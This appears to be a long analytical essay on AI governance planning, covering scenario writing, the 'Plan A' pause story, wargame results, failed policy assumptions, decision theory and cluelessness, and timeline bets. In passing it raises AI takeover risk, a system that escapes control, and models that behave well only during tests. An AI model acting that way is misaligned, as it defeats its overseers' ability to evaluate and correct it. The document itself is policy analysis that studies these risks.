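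The AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks of narrative scenarios. Readers can get stuck on details that don't matter, because a story doesn't indicate which ones do. A busy official can take in a list of principles much faster than a long narrative. Writers may also gloss over something they don't understand and still come away more confident. The group considers anchoring on one story the most serious danger, since people tend to judge an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail.

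A convincing story is only a minimum standard, because a policy that works in one plausible future may fail in most others. For a modest policy, the group suggests finding a future in which it makes a difference and asking how much that future differs from the one the writer expects. For example, liability law might matter a great deal if the main danger is criminal misuse of AI. A supporter would then need to argue that this danger is likely, which is more useful than debating whether liability is good in general.

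### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its own full-length attempt, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that the authors decided the United States would make only good choices. Everyone else has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart the United States when they have reason to.

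In the story, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. AI progress then continues under a limit on capabilities that they raise together. In the mid-2030s, they hold the limit at roughly the level of the best human experts for several years and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment.

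The agreement relies on estimates rather than trust. It assumes that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and that the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. Stating these figures is useful because it makes the plan easier to criticize. For example, if inspectors found only 95% of the chips, the hidden share would be more than three times as large. If the time a secret project needed shrank in proportion, a decade would become about three years, and the pause might have to end before the alignment work was finished. The true relationship may not be proportional, and a critic could usefully examine that.

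Other critics have focused on politics. One reader, who praised the plan's detail, said it seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI and rivalry with China as one problem, though most politicians treat them as separate issues. The reader also asked why a government alarmed by AI wouldn't take over the companies, an outcome that isn't among the many in the plan. The reader mainly wanted a list of the plan's political assumptions, which is also the first step in assumption-based planning.

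Another critic accepted that the inspections would expose and discourage cheating, but pointed out that people still have to interpret what inspectors find. A regulator who wants the deal to survive may decide that missing chips are an accounting error. Plan A covers this danger in its appendix on possible failures, which includes regulators who defer too much to companies and leaders who approve risky systems because they want to succeed. The critic objected that the plan sets no standard of conduct for the people making these judgements.

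Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A as a minimum standard, and asks anyone who prefers another policy to show that it would lead somewhere at least as good. That is a fair challenge to people who have no plan, but it doesn't answer those who doubt that the United States would act so wisely. Plan A depends on that assumption more than on any of the estimates about chips. A planner choosing goals now could drop the assumption and see which parts of Plan A would still be worth having. Better records of where chips go probably would be, since a government could use them to enforce export controls without any deal.

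### Letting other people play the actors

Someone who writes a scenario decides what everyone in it does, and can assume cooperation without noticing. In a role-play game, other people make those decisions. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

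Players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some of these decisions secret. A facilitator uses dice to help work out the consequences, including whether the most advanced AI in the game turns out to be safe.

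Several results bear on goals that other methods tend to rate highly:

- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected.
- No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of the players came from backgrounds that had made them familiar with those concerns.
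- Governments mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared. Sometimes they took strong action on safety early and then turned to other matters.
- American elections, particularly those in which a Republican replaced a Democrat, often upset agreements with other countries.
- In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason for China's actions against Taiwan, which led it to seize the island's chip factories.

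The Taiwan result could improve the earlier analysis of chip export controls, whose three causal paths did not include a war over chip factories. The first two results suggest that a planner should not count on a pause unless she can explain why the leading developers would keep to it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best outcomes came from early recognition of the danger, years of building trust, and agreements with rigorous verification, though even then a roll of the dice usually decided whether the AI was safe.

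However, the game's rules produced some of these results. The designers deliberately made companies outrun any government that didn't act early, so most governments would be expected to fall behind. The refusal to delay was more of a free choice, but the game has conditions for winning, and players face no real danger when they gamble with humanity's future. The authors also found that even American players were poor at switching between portraying presidents of different parties, which weakens the result about elections.

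The 43 games are also far from independent tests. Three facilitators who had helped design the game ran them all, regularly exchanged lessons, and wrote up the results themselves. Only 17 games have records on the standard form. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk, and most of the in-person games took place in Britain or the United States. The games are therefore useful for showing how a plan could fail, but the share of games in which something happened is a poor guide to its probability.

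### Three assumptions that failed

In each of the following cases, an assumption behind a popular governance goal has since failed, but part of the goal has survived.

#### Training-compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The assumption is that a model's capability tracks the computing power used to train it. This was a sensible approximation when the largest training runs reliably produced the most capable models. Developers can also estimate how many operations they will use before training begins.

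In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model whose results improve when it uses more computing power on each answer. Two models with equal training could now differ in ability because one uses more computing power per answer. Better algorithms also weaken the link between the computing power used in training and ability. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 4 × 10²³ in three years, far below the threshold. Plan A faces a similar problem later, since Astral Codex Ten notes that inspections would stop working once people could train dangerous systems on ordinary academic hardware.

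CFG suggests that the EU consider raising its threshold as leading models use more computing power and training methods change. A higher threshold would exclude models that are no longer exceptional, but it would also miss more of the dangerous models that had become cheap to train, so no single threshold can correct both errors. The threshold is still useful as a quick first filter, and the Act lets the European Commission designate models below it on other grounds. Planners can still identify dangerous models, but they have to rely more on testing and less on how much computing power was used in training.

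#### Pledges to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The pledge would hold only if rivals' conduct made no difference. The original policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, but not in response to ordinary competition.

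Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company far ahead loses little by pausing. The remaining pledge is weakest in a close race, when a pause is most needed because models of technology races predict the most corner-cutting.

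The *Intelligence Rising* games had pointed to this weakness before the policy changed, and a writer who asked about each company's incentives would probably have found it too, though that is easy to say in hindsight. The new policy relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps, which outsiders can use even if no company pauses. Developers can still halt work when they find a problem, but a planner can no longer treat a voluntary pledge as a substitute for a law or agreement that also binds rivals.

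#### Government AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. People who supported the institutes as a lasting source of independent testing assumed that the institutes' mandates would survive a change of government.

The American institute's mandate changed after an election. In June 2025, five months after Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Commerce renamed it CAISI and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign regulation that it considered burdensome. Britain's institute kept its mandate when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. But in February 2025 the same Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious security risks, leaving out bias and freedom of speech, so a mandate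 can also change without an election.

Much of the testing capacity survived in both countries. The Institute for Progress still proposes to build on CAISI, and CFG presents the British institute's rapid hiring as a model for the rest of Europe. Supporters who valued the institutes for tests of dangerous capabilities therefore lost little, while those who wanted research on discrimination lost most of the benefit. Planners should write down which function they want from an institution, because the institution may survive without performing it.

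### How often hidden assumptions fail

Compute thresholds, pause pledges and safety institutes are useful examples because something went wrong with each of them. They show that such failures happen, but we can't tell from them how common the failures are. Estimating that would require a list of goals that planners had declared robust at a certain date, including those that later worked well, and a check of how each turned out. Nobody appears to have published such a study for AI policy or for assumption-based planning in general.

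The closest substitute is Dewar's estimate that a typical application of his method finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Dewar developed the method himself, and his estimate counts assumptions that could fail, not those that did. His example of the American lead in long-range weapons would count even though the lead lasted. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a short description of his book, claims that people can "often" trace unwelcome surprises to a failed assumption that leaders had overlooked or forgotten. Even an exact figure in place of "often" would not show how common such failures are among plans in general, because it would cover only plans that ended in a surprise.

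None of the robustness summaries for CFG's twenty recommended options describes a scenario in which the option would do harm. Eleven rate the option lower in at least one scenario, eight with terms such as "less urgent" or "lower urgency" and three by calling its value only "moderate". The other nine describe the option as useful or better in every scenario, although one adds that the EU's code of practice for AI companies might need stricter measures alongside it in the Take-off scenario.

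CFG selected these twenty options partly for their robustness, which weakens the evidence from finding no harmful scenario for any of them. If they were a random sample of AI policies and the assessors never missed a harm, we could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of such policies have a harmful scenario. But suppose 16 of 40 options could do harm in some scenario, and the assessors noticed half of these and dropped them. Of the 32 options left, 8 would still be harmful in some scenario, so a random choice of twenty would include about five of them, though the published paragraphs would show none.

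Some of the harms that CFG mentions outside these summaries could be tied to a scenario. CFG warns that Europe could appear to take sides if it used verification tools on only one of the great powers. That seems most likely in Arms Race, where CFG calls the same tools "essential" in its robustness paragraph. CFG also warns that a compromised AI system for cyber defence would be a valuable target for attackers, yet in the corresponding paragraph it rates such systems "critical" in the scenarios with the worst cyber threats.

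The count therefore shows that CFG's summaries don't describe any scenario in which an option would be harmful. Such scenarios may still exist, and the count doesn't measure how often policies that pass these tests later fail. CFG has promised to update its analysis as evidence accumulates, and it could use those updates to start tracking failures. It could publish one load-bearing assumption for each of the twenty options now, with a signpost and a date for checking it, and later report how many assumptions had failed.

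## Can any goal be independent of scenario?

The claim that a goal can be independent of scenario has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version is that some goal helps in every possible scenario, so that V(g,s) is always above zero. The weak version is that some goal helps in every scenario worth planning for. If the strong version were true of a goal, a planner could pursue it without building scenarios, but if only the weak version were true, she would still have to defend her list of scenarios.

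### Goals that are useful for almost any purpose

The best candidates for a scenario-independent goal are those that would serve almost any later plan, such as learning more about AI, putting competent people in charge, and making sure they can act. A government may not yet know whether it will need a treaty or a licensing system, but it will want to understand AI in either case.

A theorem proved by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967 supports the case for knowledge. It shows that a rational decision maker never expects to do worse by collecting free information before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) points out that Frank Ramsey had reached the result in an unpublished note and Hosiasson had anticipated it in 1931.

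Suppose a government must decide whether to require licences for frontier models. It thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard. The figure is invented.

| Option | Alignment hard (40%) | Alignment easy (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require licences | 10 | −5 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without more information, the government requires licences and expects 1 point. Now suppose it can run a free test of whether alignment is hard, and the test is right 80% of the time in either case. If the result is "hard", the government requires licences. If the result is "easy", the chance that alignment is hard falls to about 14%, so it does nothing. Before seeing the result, the government expects 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 points, so the test is worth 1.6 points.

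The reason is general. Whatever the test reports, the government can still do what it would have done without it, and it will switch only if it expects to gain. With e for a test result, a for an action and U for its value:

Σ P(e) × max over a of E[U(a) given e] ≥ max over a of E[U(a)]

A test that was right only 55% of the time would neither help nor do harm, because the government would require licences whatever the result.

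This is weaker than the strong claim, even for a government acting alone. If alignment is hard, the government gets 10 points without the test and an average of 8 with it, because one test in five wrongly leads it to do nothing. If alignment is easy, the test raises its average from −5 to −1. In a scenario matrix, the test would therefore score −2 under hard alignment and +4 under easy alignment. Good's theorem guarantees that the weighted average of the columns won't be negative, but it doesn't guarantee this for each column, and only a test that never misled anyone would avoid a negative score in both.

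The theorem also assumes that the information is free, that the decision maker updates her probabilities correctly, and that learning something doesn't change how her options turn out. The last assumption often fails when other people can react. Suppose AI will bring 100 units of wealth to one of two countries and nothing to the other, with equal odds. Wealth has diminishing returns for both, with w units worth √w. A treaty to share the gains equally would be worth √50, or about 7.1, to each. Without it, each expects 0.5 × √100 = 5. If a free and perfectly accurate forecast reveals the winner before they sign, the winner will refuse to share. The forecast therefore leaves both countries worse off in expectation. The race models gave another example, in which knowing a rival's strength encourages corner-cutting.

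Wheeler describes a standard defence of the theorem: apparent exceptions involve a hidden drawback to learning. On this view, the drawback of getting the forecast was losing the treaty. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* instead treats the general conclusion as false and looks for the proof's hidden presuppositions. Either way, a planner has to check who else will react before she can call a research programme safe, and how they react depends on the scenario.

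### Directions that many value systems favour

The treaty in that example is close to a real proposal. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that as long as nobody knows who will build advanced AI, most parties would benefit from an insurance-like scheme for sharing the gains. They reach this and other conclusions by what they call a "vector field" approach. They look for directions in which superintelligence should move policy whatever values a person starts with, rather than defending one set of values.

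Let X be the weight someone now gives to an aim, such as economic equality, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. Then f_Y(X) is the weight that person should give the aim in those circumstances. The method is useful if f follows some pattern, such as everyone having reason to give the aim more weight than they do now. If every ideology needed its own answer, f would be just what the paper calls a "lookup table".

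A basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone in the world would take 5% of world output if the economy were roughly 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017. If AI produced that much growth, the case for such a payment would be stronger than it is now, whether people care a lot about equality or only a little. Similarly, a planner who cares slightly about farm animals will ban factory farming once her country is rich enough, though one who doesn't care about them at all never will.

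The paper excludes shared patterns that nobody would welcome as general rules. For example, two hostile states might each acquire a stronger reason to attack the other, but nobody would want a general rule to attack more.

This tests a goal against different values while holding the scenario nearly fixed, since the paper assumes that superintelligence may arrive this century and transform the economy. A planner who wanted goals that are robust to both values and scenarios would have to score each goal under every combination of the two. With three value systems and four scenarios, each goal would need twelve scores.

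One of the paper's recommendations, "conditional stabilization," deals with scenarios by including a condition in the goal. It means taking drastic measures, possibly including intensive global surveillance, if a catastrophic failure of coordination would otherwise follow. As worded, it calls for nothing drastic in safer futures. But someone has to judge whether the condition holds, and for a surveillance system to be ready in time, it would have to exist in the safer futures too. Bostrom and colleagues themselves warn that automated surveillance could let a regime stay in power without the support of the public or the wider elite.

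They don't claim that their list is complete, and they leave the design of concrete policies to later work. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* complains that this makes it hard to tell how many of the important considerations they have found, or what the list is for. The complaint is fair if a reader wants a programme for government. The list is more useful for checking such a programme, because a planner can use it to ask whether her goal moves policy in a direction that only her own side would want.

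### A scenario against every goal

The strong claim, that a goal holds up in every possible scenario, is false for any goal with real effects. For any effect the goal has, there is a possible scenario in which that effect sets off a disaster. For example, a government testing body trains skilled staff, and one of them could go on to build the system that escapes control. The scenario doesn't have to be likely, because a single exception refutes a claim about every possible scenario.

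A supporter of the testing body can reasonably ignore such an easy objection, but the risk of a bad government taking over the body is harder to ignore. The body would have technical experts, access to unreleased models and close contacts in every leading company, all of which would be useful to a government that wanted to use AI to entrench itself.

Whether this counts against the weak claim depends on which scenarios are worth planning for. If a planner chooses those scenarios after scoring, any goal can pass, because she can dismiss the scenarios in which it fails as far-fetched. A cut-off based on probability alone is also unsafe. Suppose the testing body is worth 3 points in ordinary scenarios and −300 if a bad government captures it. By the break-even formula, its expected value is negative if the chance of capture is above 3/303, or about 1%. A planner who ignored every scenario with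 a probability below 5% could therefore leave out capture even when it makes the body's expected value negative.

A better rule is to keep any scenario that could plausibly change whether the goal's expected value is positive or negative, and to list the scenarios before scoring. The testing body might then fail the weak claim but still be worth building, if capture is possible but unlikely enough. A planner could also reduce the harm from capture, for example by making the body's legal powers expire unless parliament renews them. This would protect less well against a future government that ignores parliament than against one that needs its votes. A hostile parliament could also let a useful body lapse.

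### What a goal loses by being general

The reader who told Muehlhauser that work on intermediate goals was neglected also said that good ones had not been hard to find. The reader's example was that people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions when needed. From this goal, the reader derived specific policies, including clear lines of responsibility when militaries buy AI and outcome-based regulation designed by experts.

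Muehlhauser replied that there was no consensus even on goals of this kind. Some people objected more because they doubted the goal would matter much than because they expected harm. The reader then refined the goal, saying that officials need good incentives and room to act as well as knowledge.

Both had a point, because a goal is easier to agree on when it is less specific about what to do. The table shows versions of one goal, from most general to most specific.

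| Goal | What it rules out | Where it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Better decisions about AI | Almost nothing | Nowhere, if "better" means better for the world |
| Officials who understand AI | Leaving the subject to companies | Under a government with bad aims |
| A testing agency with 184 staff and $84 million a year | Other uses of the money and staff | Also where its tests give false reassurance |

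The goal of "better decisions" passes every test because its definition includes success. Someone who wants to halt AI development and someone who wants to speed it up can both support it, each expecting to win the argument about which decisions are better. The agency can fail in more ways, but it is the only one of the three that a legislature could fund.

Even if the general goal is robust, the specific one may not be. Suppose better decisions are worth 10 points in every scenario and worse ones are worth −10. If the agency improves decisions 70% of the time and makes them worse 30% of the time, it is worth 4 points on average. In a scenario where ministers use its results to justify what they had already decided, those percentages might be reversed, and the agency would then be worth −4. The planner therefore has to test whether the agency would improve decisions in each scenario.

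The reader's own policies show the same trade-off. Clear responsibility for military purchases seems unlikely to do harm in any common scenario, but it would probably affect only a small part of the transition. Regulation based on outcomes could affect far more, but it depends on regulators being able to observe those outcomes, which they might not be able to do if models behave well only during tests. When a goal passes every scenario, a planner should therefore ask what it would prevent. If she can't name a budget or law it would change, the goal passed because it requires too little to conflict with any scenario.

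### Effects that nobody can foresee

So far, the planner has been able to describe the scenarios that count against her goal. Some philosophers doubt that this is enough, because she cannot describe most of what an action causes.

Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) starts with someone helping an old lady across a road. Helping her slightly alters other people's journeys, which changes when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of the help. These effects don't fade over time, because they involve more people with each generation.

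These effects don't cancel out either. If an action had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total would typically be about 80 points from zero. If one safe crossing is worth a single point, that total is far larger than its benefit. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the lady will be better overall than not helping.

Greaves doesn't think this should stop anyone from helping, because a decision depends on expected value, and the unforeseeable effects here contribute nothing to it. For every story in which helping leads to a tyrant's birth, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. This step relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probability to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. James Lenman had rejected that principle, partly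 because it can give inconsistent answers. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the principle seems to give a 50% chance that it is red if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance if you list the colours separately. Greaves replies that the principle is far less troublesome than Lenman supposed in cases like the old lady's.

She calls these cases simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Most AI governance goals seem to involve the complex kind. A testing body may catch dangerous systems, but it may also make the public trust AI too soon. A planner can't match each of these stories with an equally plausible opposite, as in the old lady's case, because it isn't equally plausible that *failing* to set up the body would catch dangerous systems.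 The principle of indifference therefore doesn't apply.

Complex cluelessness also differs from an expected value of zero. Suppose reasonable ways of weighing the evidence put the testing body's value anywhere from −2 to +5, and nothing favours one figure in that range. If someone offers to pay part of the cost, which adds 0.5 points, the range becomes −1.5 to +5.5 and the planner still can't say whether to go ahead. If the expected value had been exactly zero, the extra 0.5 would have been enough to justify going ahead.

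### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in an article also called *Cluelessness*, develops a more radical version. He is concerned with unawareness, which has two parts. People picture some outcomes too vaguely to judge how good they are, and they fail to think of others at all. His argument applies to impartial altruists, people who want to give weight to every consequence for everyone, however distant. It has three premises:

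1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason, and you can't compare the two actions.
3. Everyone's understanding of any two actions is currently that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

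Testing more scenarios may not help, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a goal is worth 5 points in every scenario the planner has listed, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that the future will resemble one of them. Those scenarios contribute 3.5 points to the goal's expected value. If the goal's average value in the remaining 30% could be anything from −20 to +20, its expected value lies between −2.5 and +9.5. To be sure that it is positive, she would have to rule out an average worse than about −12 in futures she hasn't imagined. She can at least look for assumptions that her listed scenarios share.

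DiGiovanni applies the argument to the goals that seemed safest. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), part of an earlier series, he argues that strategies in general can't be ranked once we take unawareness seriously. Elsewhere in the series, he says that leaving the hard choices to better-informed successors fails for similar reasons. *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum discussion of the philosopher's work, explains the difficulty. Saving resources gives more power to whoever decides later, and a planner can't assume they will use it wisely, even if they know more.

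### How well the replies work

One reply is that unknown benefits and harms cancel out in expectation, as they do for the old lady. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consequence should also change what you expect of the undiscovered ones, and that there is no reason for these changes to balance exactly. A commenter objected that if discoveries show which way estimates are biased, people should correct the estimates. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries point in several directions.

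His answer seems right for policy goals. Planners tend to look harder for the benefits of goals they like, so the effects they miss probably skew towards harms. That might justify marking down every favoured goal a little, but it doesn't show that we can't know how much to mark them down.

Another reply is that the argument proves too much, since it would undermine most long-range planning and perhaps ordinary decisions too. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares the argument to radical scepticism about the external world. The article argues that we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to be bad from an impartial point of view, and that we should be more confident of this than of DiGiovanni's three premises together. A critic in the comments asked how to answer someone who guessed the opposite, perhaps because the survivors might build a more peaceful world. The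 reply was that every philosophical position eventually rests on a judgement someone could dispute.

This reply is strong against the claim that no two actions can ever be compared. It gives less support to the case for a testing body, whose effects are far less obvious than those of a nuclear war. The article also proposes that an action's visible short-term value is some evidence of its long-term value. If so, this most supports goals with clear benefits now, like those that pass the no-regrets test. A testing body offers less visible benefit to extrapolate from, because much of its value lies in preventing a disaster that may never come.

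In everyday life, people also act without knowing all the consequences. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that similar arguments would apply to self-interest, yet he still would not walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how traffic works and have long experience of avoiding it, but have neither advantage when judging the future of the cosmos. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that there is no clear line between decisions we understand well enough and those we don't.

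Even without a clear line, a planner can make a safer claim by claiming less. Every possibility that DiGiovanni raises could undermine the claim that "the testing body will improve the total value of the future." Far fewer could undermine the claim that "the testing body will lower the chance of an AI disaster in this country over the next ten years," which planners can also compare with the record of other safety agencies. An official with a duty to protect the public may need only the narrower claim. DiGiovanni accepts that honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. The weak claim is most defensible with a time limit and a stated purpose, though a philanthropist who cares about the whole future needs a further argument to use it.

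Some people answer that we have to choose anyway, so we may as well carry on as before. If the argument for cluelessness is wrong, the old plan is still best, and if it is right, no other plan is better. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't provide an impartial reason for the choice. Other reasons, such as the cost to taxpayers, may then matter more and could favour a different plan. So the first answer gives a planner a reason not to drop her goal because of cluelessness alone, but no new evidence that the goal helps.

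In 2026 a competition for critiques of the argument received 76 essays. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the three judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds, though they found several replies promising. One judge was DiGiovanni himself, so their verdict is limited evidence that the argument withstood the critiques.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that preferences should come in degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the earlier table, expected value ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 for verification research and from −0.7 to 4.7 for export controls as the chance of short timelines varied from 20% to 80%. Verification research therefore scores (3 − 2)/(1.5 + 2.7), or about 0.24, over export controls. A score of 1 or more would mean that the ranges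 don't overlap. A judge doubted that anyone could say where such ranges begin and end when the question is about the whole future.

The winning essay argued that even a planner who can't settle on one set of probabilities can reject some options. If an option isn't the best under any reasonable set of probabilities, then under standard assumptions some random choice among the others has a higher expected value under all of them. In the same table, government testing staff are such an option. They help in every scenario, but if the chance of short timelines is 20%, a coin toss between export controls and verification research would be worth 1.9 points, compared with 1.6 for testing staff. If the chance is 80%, the coin toss would be worth 3.1 points, compared with 1.9. A judge questioned whether such a planner must prefer the coin toss, and whether she could identify these options in practice.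 If the argument holds, though, she could be justified in rejecting a goal that helps in every scenario she has listed.

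## Betting on one scenario, spreading bets and keeping options open

Testing staff were a worse choice than the coin toss because they never help much. A robust goal can also be the wrong choice if it never helps much and a narrower goal does far more good in the scenario it suits.

Suppose a robust goal is worth 1 point in every scenario, while a specialised goal is worth 10 points in a scenario with a probability of 0.2 and nothing in the others. The robust goal has an expected value of 1 and the specialised goal 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the specialised goal is better even though it will probably achieve nothing. But if the specialised goal does 2 points of harm in the other scenarios, its expected value falls to 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4, and the robust goal is better. If it instead produces something worth 1 point in those scenarios, its expected value rises to 2.8. A planner who wants to bet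 on one scenario therefore needs to know what effects the specialised goal would have in the others.

She also needs to know how much difference her effort can make in each scenario, which people in the field call leverage. Leverage can be low in a likely scenario if companies would solve its problems on their own, or in a terrible scenario if nothing would help.

### Short timelines or long ones

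In AI governance, the dispute about betting on one scenario is mostly about timelines. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that planners should prepare for the whole range of timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years away. He later told Wiblin that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. As an illustration, he uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. On that forecast, someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

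Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* lists two common reasons for concentrating on short timelines: fewer people are working on them, and AI is more likely to take over in them. If only two years remain, governments and new researchers have little time to join in, so each person already prepared contributes a larger share of the total effort. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* adds that measures are easier to design for a world that still resembles today's. The commenter also expects most work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if AI arrives sooner.

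The case for long-horizon work is that some projects produce benefits only after years. Ord's examples include founding a research field, completing a doctorate and building a movement. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have real influence. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving within that time, so he thinks a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

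More generally, if p is the chance that AI arrives before a slow project pays off, the project must be worth 1/(1 − p) times as much as a quick alternative. With Ord's 20%, that is 1.25 times. With the commenter's 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, it is twice as much, though the comparison is rough because the two milestones differ. Even twice as much is not a very demanding requirement, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

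But the formula treats the quick alternative as equally valuable whenever AI arrives, and Ord accepts that work done now may be worth more because so few people are doing it. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He also expects the world of 2035 to have different leaders, technologies and perhaps leading companies, and thinks American export controls may have backfired by then. A slow project designed around today's agencies could therefore be of little use even if it finishes on time.

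#### Putting numbers on leverage

The forum version of Forethought's note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates one part of leverage that the usual arguments leave out, which is how good the future would be if an AI takeover were prevented. The better that future, the more good prevention does. Two of the note's contributors estimated its value if full automation of AI research came in 2027, 2035 or 2045, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

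For the 2027 scenario, one contributor multiplied the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power (76%), avoiding other catastrophes (97%), empowering people with good enough values (57%) and avoiding later failures of collective judgement (50%), which gave about 0.21. The same method gave 0.27 for the 2035 scenario, which is 29% higher. The other contributor's figures were 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, which is 54% higher. On these estimates, someone should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by roughly 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one.

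According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition, but funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a hurry. The note tentatively recommends focusing on timelines closer to 2045 for people trying to improve futures in which AI does not take over.

These comparisons leave out how likely each scenario is. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points in the 2027 scenario and by 1 point in the 2035 scenario. With the higher set of figures, her leverage is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 in 2027 and 1 × 0.27 = 0.27 in 2035. But if she gives the 2027 scenario a 20% chance and the 2035 scenario a 40% chance, the expected values are 0.084 and 0.108, so she should work on the 2035 scenario.

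The note describes several of its inputs as "illegible guesses", and the two contributors' figures for 2027 differ almost fivefold. The advice that the right bet depends on who is making it is more reliable than any of these numbers, because it requires only that skilled people can change tasks faster than funding can produce more of them.

### Spreading bets across a field

Researchers and funders can make different bets, so the field as a whole can cover scenarios that no single goal covers. The table compares the benefits of four ways to spend the same budget, using invented figures and assuming that half the money buys half the benefit.

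| Use of the budget | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | 3 | 3 |
| Emergency response team | 8 | 0 |
| Doctoral training | 0 | 8 |
| Half on the team, half on training | 4 | 4 |

The split beats testing staff in both scenarios, although neither half is robust on its own. A planner who screened goals one at a time for robustness would have rejected both halves.

Spreading money does not always raise expected value, though. If short timelines have a 60% chance, funding the emergency team alone has an expected value of 4.8 points, compared with 4 for the split. The split does better when each goal has diminishing returns. If half the money bought 70% of the benefit, the split would be worth 5.6 points in either scenario. Diminishing returns seem realistic for AI governance, where the first few specialists can take the most important jobs and later recruits do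 less urgent work.

A small funder should therefore look at what others already cover. Ord thinks governments and universities prepare too little for an early arrival, while people who already work on the AI transition hedge heavily against one and may undervalue projects that take five years or more. He admits that nobody can easily see the full portfolio. Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* disagrees about these specialists, arguing that too many of them try to solve alignment and too few try to lengthen timelines. The commenter adds that reports on other AI problems almost never explain how anyone would solve those problems if timelines were short. Counting projects by the timelines they assume would settle part of this dispute.

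#### When two bets undo each other

A portfolio also needs goals that can coexist. Tighter chip export controls and treaty-verification research look like a good pair, because the controls do best under short timelines and the research under long ones. In the earlier scenario matrix, their combined scores are 7 in both short-timeline scenarios and, under long timelines, 6 if alignment is hard and 0 if it is easy. The average is 5, the highest of any pair, followed by 4.75 for testing staff and verification research.

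Adding the two scores works only if the controls don't change how useful the research is. If the controls damage relations enough to make China much less likely to sign a treaty, the research might be worth 3 points instead of 9 in the long, hard scenario. The pair's average would then drop to 3.5, and the planner should combine the research with testing staff instead.

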